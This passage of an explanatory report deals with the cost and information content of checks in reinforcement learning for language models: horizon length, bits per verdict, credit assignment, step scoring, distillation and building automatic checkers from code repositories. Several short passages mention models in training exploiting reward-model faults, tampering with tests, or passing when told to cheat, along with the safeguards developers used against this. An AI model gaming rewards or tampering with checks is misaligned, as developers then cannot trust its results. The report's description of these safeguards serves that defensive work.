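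Developers can reduce the total delay by using each round of checking for several updates. In one run described in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model produced 8,192 attempts at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches of 512, one per update. At that rate, 1,000 updates need only 63 rounds of checking, so a one-day delay per round adds about nine weeks instead of 2.7 years. But by the sixteenth update, the model has changed 15 times since it made the attempts. This mismatch also limits how far developers can overlap generation with checking.

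### Cotra's effective horizon length

The mathematics attempts in these studies take minutes. For a task that takes weeks, even producing the attempts could become too expensive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this part of a forecast of when "transformative AI", meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth, would become affordable to train. She estimated the computation needed as

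training compute = *F* × *H* × *K*·*P*^α

- *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would get in one second.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- *K* and α are constants estimated from earlier training results. *K*·*P*^α is the number of stretches of experience, each of length *H*, that the model needs.

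*Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post about forecasting, quotes Cotra's definition of *H* as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. *H* is longer when feedback is rare, noisy or biased, when consequences take time to unfold, when chance plays a large part, or when important situations seldom come up. It therefore combines the delay, information content and error of checks in one number.

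Cotra's example is a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to learn a game well, so she sets *H* at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumes a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 65 billion hour-long examples:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

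(The calculation printed in her report has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, but her total matches 3 billion.) She estimated the cost at $200 million. If one second of experience were enough to judge a change, it would be 3,600 times lower, about $60,000.

Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible for transformative AI. Her median estimate was about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons centred on 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 for horizons centred on nine hours, and 10^38 for horizons centred on a year. She argued that the horizon could be long because such an AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting over whole generations, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

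The formula counts only computation, leaving out reviewers' wages and waiting time. Cotra imagines a model that spends a few subjective years writing a novel before a person gives feedback. Fast hardware might cut the writing to a few hours of real time, but it would not reduce the time the person needs to read the novel.

### Why the horizon may be short after all

Cotra also lists ways in which training for long tasks might need only a short horizon. A person can reward behaviour that usually leads to good results without waiting for the results, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework or brushing their teeth. This works only as well as the person can judge which behaviour will lead to good results.

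Long decisions also consist of short steps of reasoning. Developers could train a model on the steps, chain many together to reach a decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, by searching many possible moves and then imitating the result of the search.

Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without further training. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers would eventually learn the rules and calculate correctly with numbers of any length. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because the same rules apply at every length, while running a company for ten years involves problems that never arise in the first week.

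The long part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. The agent needs a huge number of short examples to learn to move, but very few long ones to learn to keep going left. If it trains on a million one-step examples and ten 10,000-step examples, the average example is about 1.1 steps long. She notes that OpenAI's Dota agent, which had a horizon of about two minutes, beat people in games that lasted about twenty minutes, mainly because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

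How much this helps depends on the mix of short-horizon and long-horizon skills in the training data. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

She also points out that a model may need to act only at the start of a long process. It then uses no computation while the process runs, which makes training cheaper but no faster, because the update still has to wait for the outcome.

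### Problems with the concept

Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and its definition is part of the difficulty. The definition and the summary by the research organisation Epoch AI both describe *H* as an amount of data, but in the formula it is measured in seconds. Converting data to seconds requires an assumption about how much data makes up a second of experience.

It is also unclear whether a horizon belongs to a task or to a way of training. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens, which is 300 billion examples if each token counts as one. If an example is a passage of 2,048 tokens, the most the model could process at once, it had about 146 million. GPT-3 learned from the same text both to predict the next word of a common phrase, which needs only the shorter horizon, and to keep a story consistent, which needs the longer one.

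Cotra forecast human-level AI around the 2050s, which many forecasters now think is too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, attributes the late date mainly to her estimate of how fast training methods would improve. She assumed about 30 per cent a year, but later data suggested about 200 per cent. The choice of horizon made little difference. Using only her middle case, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast because that case was already close to the average of all her cases.

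The post also argues that the shortest horizon is no longer plausible, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, without yet matching people overall. This argument confuses the length of the tasks a model can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures in human working time, with the amount of experience the model needed per useful piece of feedback. A model could learn from short examples and still complete long tasks, as Cotra suggested. AI Futures Project notes that it uses "horizon" differently from her.

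Her formula probably overstates how many long attempts a current model needs. *K*·*P*^α counts all the examples in training, whereas RL now starts with a model that has already learned a lot from text. Li and colleagues needed about 100,000 to 200,000 attempts to reach their target, not billions. However, they were improving an existing skill, and teaching one that the text hardly covers may take many more attempts.

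### Can a model learn from eventual results?

Most bad work eventually becomes apparent. Software with a hidden fault crashes, and a poor head of marketing fails to bring in customers. Some people therefore think that difficulty in checking matters mainly for work like building bridges, where failure comes late and does great harm. For most other work, in their view, a developer could wait for the outcome and use it as the reward.

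AI Futures Project points out that a model can't practise founding a company or leading a political campaign a billion times a day. Even a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours of play. Copies of a model can play at the same time, so those hours mostly add to the computing bill. The number of rounds that must run one after another is a harder limit. If a model learned to run businesses as efficiently as Li and colleagues' model improved at mathematics, it would need at least 15 rounds of 8,192 businesses each. If each round took a year to produce results, training would take at least 15 years. If each business needed $100,000 of starting capital, every round would tie up $819 million.

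Defenders of real-world results can reply that an AI already able to make long plans could take on a new project for a promised reward at the end, without repeated attempts at that project. People went to the Moon without having practised on earlier Moon landings. But this doesn't explain how the AI became capable in the first place. The engineers behind the Moon landing had also spent years testing engines and flying shorter missions, which gave them results long before 1969.

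## How much one verdict teaches, and what partial verdicts add

A model that trains on pass-or-fail checks gets only the final verdict, whether the task took a minute of arithmetic or several hours of programming. An engineer who tests a rocket engine learns more, because instruments also record which part failed and when.

### The information in a pass or a fail

Information theory measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model's pass rate on a task is *p*, the average number of bits in a verdict is

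*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes 50 per cent of the time, and 0.29 bits when it passes 5 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, a pass carries 4.3 bits, but 19 verdicts out of 20 are failures, which carry only 0.07 bits each. The average is symmetrical around a pass rate of 50 per cent, so it is also 0.29 bits at 95 per cent.

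The table applies this to the $86 that OpenAI calculated as the cost of an expert's first grading of a professional task. The last two columns give the chance that a group of attempts includes at least one pass and one fail.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Price per bit, at $86 a check | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | $86 | 99% | over 99.9% |
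| 20% | 0.72 | $119 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.29 | $300 | 34% | 96% |
| 2% | 0.14 | $608 | 15% | 73% |
| 1% | 0.08 | $1,064 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | about $7,500 | 1% | 6% |

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all pass. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 64 attempts at a 2 per cent pass rate, that is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73 per cent. The other 27 per cent of the time, the developer pays $5,504 for 64 checks that don't change the model. Raising the chance of at least one pass to 95 per cent takes 149 attempts.

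When only one of 64 attempts passes, it gets an advantage of +7.94 and each failure gets −0.13, so the update reinforces whatever the model did in that one attempt, whether or not it contributed to the success. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out in *bits per sample* that training at low pass rates therefore alternates between batches with almost no information and sudden spikes of it. He thinks self-play has worked so well in games because a program that plays a near-equal opponent wins about half the time. For other work, somebody has to find tasks of the right difficulty, which is why buyers of training environments ask for minimum pass rates.

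### Ord's comparison with text prediction

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compared RL with ordinary text prediction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token of text prediction can supply at most about 16 bits. Most tokens are easy enough to guess that they supply far less, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's estimated capacity of 3 × 10^13 bits by the 10^13 tokens he thinks it trained on, which also gives 3 bits per token.

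In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in its second, so Ord estimates that long reasoning yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For agent tasks, METR's tests allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens each. Ord guesses that a million of those were output, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. By these figures, a token of text prediction offers over 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning practice, and over 3 million times as much as a token of a long agent task.

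Patel adds that each sample is also less informative for most of training. Seeing the correct next token gives a model −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to that token, so less expected tokens give more. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, seeing the answer gives 16.6 bits, while a verdict on the model's own guess gives 0.0002. The two are comparable only once the pass rate is already high. Patel argues that this is a small part of training, because scaling laws suggest that raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

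Ord's numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. He notes that graded rewards could raise the limit for RL, since a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32 bits, but he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others. It nearly always helps to know whether an attempt succeeded, but hardly ever to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

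Ord's best guess is that RL works anyway because it builds deep skill in a narrow area. DeepMind once had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If he is right, models trained with more and more RL will keep improving on the tasks developers choose, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. He offers no experiment to test this hypothesis.

Ord counts bits per token because his concern is computing costs. When a check costs a hundred times as much as the attempt, bits per *check* matter more. By that measure, a million-token attempt is no worse than a thousand-token attempt with the same pass rate, because each ends in a verdict worth at most one bit. Long tasks are more expensive to learn from mainly because each check takes longer and the model passes less often.

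### How much can a model do with so few bits?

A month before Ord's essay, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab made the same count and drew a more optimistic conclusion. The company's *LoRA Without Regret* tests LoRA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In its smallest form, LoRA adds 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, or 0.04 per cent. In RL on mathematics problems, training only these parameters improved the model as much as training all the weights.

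Schulman had expected this. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, each update is a direction computed from the attempt, multiplied by the advantage. The direction doesn't depend on the reward, so the update carries information about the reward only through the advantage. One of the runs made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits, which 3 million parameters can easily store. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train R1-Zero would supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet the training raised the model's AIME score fivefold.

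The low ceiling applies to this family of methods. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict what happens in its environment might learn much more from each attempt. Patel makes the same point with the example of a repeat entrepreneur, who learned mostly from what she saw while running her last company and very little from whether it succeeded.

The July 2026 blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that bits per token is the wrong measure of efficiency. Text prediction supplies many more bits than RL, but most of them concern incidental wording and act as noise for a model that needs to learn one task, while RL's few bits are all about success. The post's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation gives a signal at every token and should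 do much better if the number of bits determined efficiency. The post gives no figures for this comparison, and it labels the whole argument speculative.

Ord's critics accept his arithmetic, and they also accept that RL works only on a model that can already do the task some of the time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* concedes that RL can't teach a language from scratch, and that developers increasingly train models on examples of agent work before RL to raise the pass rate. The dispute is therefore about how far RL can improve a model from its starting ability. A few hundred kilobytes of verdicts can turn a model that sometimes solves competition problems into one that usually does. Counting bits can't settle whether a similar amount could teach a model to run a clinical trial, because that depends on how much of the skill the model already has from text.

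### Which step earned the reward?

The update also has to spread its one verdict over everything the model did. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. Software agents in one project averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per attempt, where a turn is one action and the response to it. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, then does dozens of things correctly but still fails, GRPO penalises the correct actions as much as the wrong one.

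Averaging over many attempts helps show which actions mattered, but it takes a lot of verdicts and can't separate the effects of actions that always occur together. A verdict can't distinguish a sound general method from a shortcut that happens to suit the problem, and the model tries the shortcut far more often. Patel suspects this is why models win coding competitions but leave obvious bugs in real projects.

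The direct way to find out whether a step mattered is to restore the situation just before it, do something else, finish the task both ways and compare the results. Zhang proves that the average of such comparisons gives an unbiased answer if everything else stays the same. However, each comparison needs another finished attempt and another check. With eight alternatives for each of 64 steps, a developer would need 512 more checks, costing about $44,000 at $86 each, to understand a single attempt. The method also works only when someone can restore the situation, which an engineer can do by copying a software project but nobody can do for a negotiation with a client.

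Without such experiments, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which is roughly like an agent that restarts a server exactly when a hidden fault is present and succeeds on every attempt. The logs would be identical whether the restarts rescued the attempts in which they occurred, or were unnecessary in those attempts and would have ruined all the others.

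Many methods therefore use an easy-to-compute guess at how much each step mattered. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures how improbable each response was under the model's own probabilities, divides this by the average for the attempt, and weights each step's credit by the result. This needs no extra checks, because the software has already recorded the probabilities. But an improbable step isn't necessarily an important one, and the model can assign a high probability to a disastrous mistake.

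### Scoring each step

A checker can also judge the steps of an attempt (process supervision) rather than only the final answer (outcome supervision). According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), one advantage is that it can catch an attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistake.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or unclear. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and trained a reward model to predict them. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying together the predicted chances that each step was correct. When it picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each test problem, the final answer was correct 78.2 per cent of the time. It consistently beat a reward model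 trained only on final answers, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent school and competition exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model trained on final answers.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of step labels. Repeating the comparison with equal data would have taken too much human labour, so Lightman and colleagues had their large reward model do the labelling instead and trained smaller models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better, although earlier research on easier, grade-school problems had found no such advantage. More importantly for training, Lightman and colleagues never used the step scores as rewards in RL. They showed that the scores are good for *choosing* among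 finished solutions, but not that a model would learn well from them.

The labellers stopped at the first mistake. A ten-step solution therefore has 11 possible verdicts (no mistake, or a first mistake at any of the ten steps), which carry at most 3.5 bits instead of 1. A person who has to read the whole solution anyway can supply the additional bits with little extra effort, as did the annotators who marked passages in long answers. If an answer key exists, though, step labels replace a check that takes almost no effort with one that takes a lot. At about 11 labels per solution, labelling R1-Zero's attempts would have required over 50 million labels.

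Lightman and colleagues reduced the amount of labelling needed by mainly showing people wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since each was sure to contain an error the model had missed. In their small-scale simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Developers who use step scores as rewards usually rely on a trained scorer, and a model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's faults, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids a trained scorer by having a program check that each step produces the type of result it should. This check is hard to fool about a step's form, but a result of the right type can still be wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the scorer without step labels. The scorer reasons through a solution step by step, predicts whether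 the outcome is correct, and is rewarded if the prediction is right. Detecting bad steps improves its predictions, so it learns to find them, at least in problems where a bad step makes the outcome wrong.

Search agents are harder to score this way, because a fruitless search isn't exactly a mistake. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress instead. After each action, an unchanging copy of the original model reads everything the agent has found so far, and the software records how probable that copy finds the known correct answer. The more improbable the answer, the larger the "gap", which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. Each action earns

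credit = log(gap before / gap after)

An action that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. An action that adds nothing gets zero, and one that leads the copy away from the answer gets negative credit. The credits add up to the total change between start and finish, so an agent can't raise its reward by padding the attempt with useless searches.

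Tao and colleagues spread the credit over several actions, because a search may only list links, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. This weakens the protection against padding. The reward still includes the ordinary verdict on the final answer. But because the credits differ between actions, the model can learn something even from a group in which every attempt fails.

On a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2 to 35.6 per cent, and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6 per cent. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include whatever ordinary RL would have achieved. The method also needs a known correct answer whose probability the software can track. Bridge designs and legal briefs have no single correct text, and those are the kinds of work for which a cheaper check would help most.

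### Judging a long work in parts

Another OpenAI project reduced how much people had to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise, then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating this until one short summary was left.

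People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on their choices. Judges checked each summary only against the text the model had just been given, which could be a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if it had covered a whole book.

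To test the result, the researchers did pay for the expensive check, in which two people read each of 40 popular new books, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, a score that some human summaries also got, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The model's whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than its work on any individual step, because mistakes from each level carried over to the next.

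The judge could not detect some of the mistakes from the text available. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A summary may also drop a detail in a detective story that seems trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment can build up through hints that are each too small to mention. Many of the finished summaries read like lists of events.

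Training on the whole tree of summaries did no better than training on one group of 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them. More training on the upper levels should have helped, because that is where the model puts the story together. Wu and colleagues suspect several possible causes, including the model's inputs at those levels, which are its own imperfect summaries and keep changing as it learns.

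The same difficulty arises wherever the parts of a job depend on one another. An engineer can approve each component of a machine and still find that two don't fit together. Two clauses of a contract can each be good on their own but contradict each other. Checking in parts works best when someone can say beforehand what each part must do for the whole to work. This is often possible for a program with well-defined modules, but much harder for a novel.

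### Making tasks longer by degrees

If a model almost never completes a long task, a developer can start with shorter ones and work up. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one example, the first problem is to find how much a babysitter earned, the second uses that amount in the price of a wallet, and the third uses the second's result. The reward depends only on the last answer, and software can compute the correct one from the known solutions.

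A 3-billion-parameter model trained for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three comparison runs used the same amount of computing. The figures are the percentages of chains solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
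| All lengths mixed together | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

The first row shows that long problems are harder than a series of short ones. The model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems but only 35.1 per cent of pairs, when it would have solved 68.5 per cent of pairs if its errors were independent. It seems to lose track of intermediate results, and practice on single problems barely helped with that.

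The gradual training also raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, while ordinary RL on single problems reached 6.9 per cent. The exam has 30 problems, so the model went from solving about 1.5 of them to about 3. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, but its scores on geometry and on a simulation game each fell by about one point.

Motwani and colleagues also worked out why gradually lengthening the chains should help. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the model completes a 10-step chain 11 per cent of the time but a 50-step chain only 0.0014 per cent of the time. The number of attempts needed for a useful update therefore rises exponentially with length. With gradual lengthening, the model has already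 mastered all but the last step, so it succeeds often enough to learn that step, and the number of attempts needed rises only in proportion to length. In their analysis, a reward for each step gives the same benefit.

The proof assumes that the extra skill needed at each length has its own separate parameters, that the model doesn't forget shorter chains as it learns longer ones, and that it masters each length before moving on. The paper's experiment didn't meet the last condition, because training moved to longer chains after a fixed number of updates, when the model was solving only 56 per cent of two-problem chains. The table is therefore good evidence for starting with short chains, but it doesn't test the predicted rate.

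Another of their experiments reduced the share of long chains, which are often the expensive examples, while keeping the total number of examples the same. With a moderate cut, the model did about as well but needed more training on the examples it had. A developer can therefore use fewer long tasks and spend more on computing instead, which is worthwhile when checks are expensive.

Outside arithmetic, it's harder to make long tasks out of short ones. A developer can join five arithmetic problems into a longer problem with a known answer, but joining five short legal memos doesn't produce a trial, and no program can work out what the right result would have been. The developer would still need real long tasks and someone to check them, although a model that had practised on shorter ones would waste fewer of those checks.

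### Token-by-token scores from a stronger model

The densest feedback comes from another model that can already do the task. In on-policy distillation, which Kevin Lu describes in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* from October 2025, a "student" model writes an attempt and a stronger "teacher" reads it. For each token, the software compares the probabilities that the two models gave it:

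reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50 per cent chance and the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 80 per cent, the reward is +0.47. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gets 10,000 scores instead of one. Lu compares ordinary RL to playing chess and hearing only who won, and distillation to having a coach grade every move. The model gets advice on the positions it reaches itself, unlike a player who copies a grandmaster's games.

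One of his examples is a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher's scores are lowest where the student's reasoning first goes wrong, and the final answer is barely penalized because it follows from that reasoning. A single verdict would not show where the mistake began.

Distillation can take far less computing than RL. The Qwen team at Alibaba reported that a small model reached 67.6 per cent on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU hours of RL, and 74.4 per cent after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation. For a more direct comparison, Lu trained a model with RL and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, where RL had taken 70. Taking into account the shorter attempts and smaller batches, Thinking Machines Lab estimates that distillation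 used 50 to 100 times less computing. In another test, the student nearly matched its teacher after practising on a single mathematics problem.

Distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill. In that comparison, the teacher had learned through RL, with a check on every attempt, and the 50- to 100-fold saving leaves out the cost of training it. Lu describes RL as a search for good strategies and distillation as a quick way to pass them on once they are found. If no model can yet plan a clinical trial well, the developer still has to pay for the checks needed to train a teacher.

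The student must also be fairly close to the teacher already. If it never produces the kind of text the teacher would write, the teacher has nothing to score highly, so Lu first trained his students on examples. Lu calls the reward "unhackable", but only in the sense that a high score always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. If the teacher makes a mistake consistently, the student learns it. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog review of later research, adds that scoring one token at a time is brittle on long tasks, where dense feedback would save the most.

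Developers have adopted the method anyway. In *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD*, Fu, Huang and colleagues list the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among those that use it or something close to it. Training software described by LMSYS (2026) can also add the teacher's scores to ordinary task rewards, so the student learns from both. When checks are expensive, the method's main attraction is that a developer needs to buy them only once. If training the first model took 5,000 expert reviews at $86 each, the reviews would cost $430,000, and every later model that learns from the first could acquire the skill without another review.

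## Automatic checkers built in advance

A developer can avoid most expert checks by paying people to build an automatic checker before training begins. If a task and its checker cost $1,000 and the model attempts the task 320 times, the setup costs about $3 per check, compared with $86 for an expert review. Running the checker usually adds only seconds or minutes of computing.

To build an automatic checker in advance, someone has to define success before seeing any attempts, in a form that a program can apply. This is easiest when the result of the work is a number.

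### Answer keys

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how much work remained after the company had gathered over a million mathematics and science questions with answers. For mathematics, the company kept only questions whose answer is a number or a formula, because a program can test whether two formulas are equal. At first, the program rejected some correct answers, such as "sqrt(13)" written in plain text.

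Science questions caused more trouble. The language models that compared answers with the key were inconsistent about whether to accept, for example, 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the key was 3.5 m/s. A model answering a question could also reason correctly but miss the expected answer because it used 9.81 m/s² for gravity instead of 9.8. Reflection AI rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants. It also removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since their keys are more likely to be wrong.

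Answer keys are of little use for most professional work, which doesn't end in a single number or formula.

### From a repository to a training task

Software already has many ready-made checks, because programmers write tests for their own use. The Qwen Team's pipeline for bug fixes relies on such tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent can do nearly all the work of building tasks from them.

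The pipeline starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. A language model separates the changes to the tests from the changes to the program, and the pipeline discards pull requests that have no tests. The agent then has to get the project running, which can be difficult because old software often depends on particular versions of other software. The agent installs what the project needs and writes a short script that runs the relevant tests and reports whether they pass.

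Two tools let the agent switch the project between its broken and repaired states. The script must fail on the broken state and pass on the repaired one. If it doesn't, the agent sees the result and tries again, within a limit of about 100 turns. These retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6 to 94 per cent on a sample of pull requests set aside for testing.

A bad script can also meet this condition. A script that only searches the source code for the text of the fix will fail before the repair and pass after it without running the program, and it will reject every correct solution that is worded differently. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model read each script and reject those that did this. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 built the tasks, 85 per cent of its scripts failed before the repair and passed after it, but only 77.8 per cent did so by running the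 code.

A script that runs properly may still reject correct solutions or accept bad ones. Reflection AI used one agent to look for ambiguity. Where practical, this agent wrote a different solution that fitted the task description and ran the tests to see whether they rejected it. Another agent listed the requirements before it saw the tests, then tried to pass the tests with incomplete or incorrect work. The company hid the tests from the model during training, deleted the project's later history so that the model couldn't copy the fix, and ran the tests on a separate machine so that the model couldn't tamper with them. Precautions like these are necessary because even well-known coding benchmarks have contained faulty tests.

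The next step is to run trial attempts. For tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Reflection AI required the reference solution to pass all five runs and a script that does nothing to fail all five. A strong model then tried each task several times. If it never succeeded, the company dropped the task, accepting that it would lose some that were merely hard. It also dropped any task on which an agent told to cheat got the full reward. From its bug-fixing tasks, it removed those that a reference model solved reliably.

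### Building tasks by the hundred thousand

Chen and colleagues started from 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025. Simple filtering, such as removing very large changes, left about a million. The agent built a valid environment for 75.9 per cent of these, which gave 717,122 tasks. Another 90,571 came from pull requests with no linked bug report, bringing the total to 807,693 tasks from nearly 53,000 repositories. At $1,000 each, the tasks would have cost over $800 million.

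Large commercial models were too expensive to run on a million candidates, so Chen and colleagues trained a smaller one. It built valid tasks in 78.4 per cent of 320 test cases, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Other pipelines also lose most of their raw material. SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, got 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, a yield of under 5 per cent, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), selected 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages without manual verification. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says improvements to the building agent raised its success rate from 16.5 to 57.2 per cent. These rates depend heavily on which candidates each project let through its first filters, so they don't show which builder is best.

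A developer can get more tasks from the same project by breaking software that works. SWE-smith, which Kourabi and Patel also describe, has a language model or a simple program insert bugs and keeps those that make at least one existing test fail. Yang and colleagues (*SWE-smith*, 2025) put the average cost of generating a bug at about two cents. That figure excludes the work of writing the existing tests, which the project's programmers did for free. Reflection AI created larger tasks by removing whole features and asking the model to rebuild them. The company had to search each copy of the project for leftovers of the deleted code.

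Automation at this scale lets errors through. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions and tests that didn't match the task. They built an agent to judge task quality, but it agreed with human labels only 79 per cent of the time.

Models nevertheless improved by training on the tasks. Chen and colleagues had a large model attempt them, then trained a smaller model to imitate 500,000 successful attempts. The smaller model's score rose from 50.3 to over 61 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in Python, and from about 31 to over 46 per cent on a version with several programming languages. In a separate RL experiment that used the scripts' results as rewards, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from about 32 to 42 per cent on the multi-language version.

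Neither experiment included a run on a smaller or more carefully made collection for comparison, so they don't show how much the last few hundred thousand tasks added. The survey *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that in two projects that built environments for practising with software tools, gains were steep from the first environments and much smaller from later ones.

### Simulated workplaces

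A model learning office work can't practise on a company's live systems, where a mistaken refund would move real money, so vendors build imitations. In one example from *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a simulated customer wants to return a purchase. The agent has to look up the order, follow the shop's written policy and issue the refund. A program then compares the shop's database with the state it should be in. The comparison takes almost no computing, and any sequence of steps that leads to the right state passes.

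The database won't show whether the agent explained the policy clearly to the customer, so that needs a different kind of check. The setup also has to handle anything the agent might reasonably do, such as opening the wrong order and going back. If a copied website breaks when the agent clicks an unexpected button, the model is penalised for the vendor's mistake.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling simulated settings. The cheapest are copies of shopping or delivery websites, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train an agent that uses a browser. More elaborate products imitate Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, and a developer can connect several of them. For example, an agent might be halfway through a programming task when it receives a request for a change on the imitation Slack. Surge AI's Corecraft simulates a whole company.

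### What tasks and environments cost

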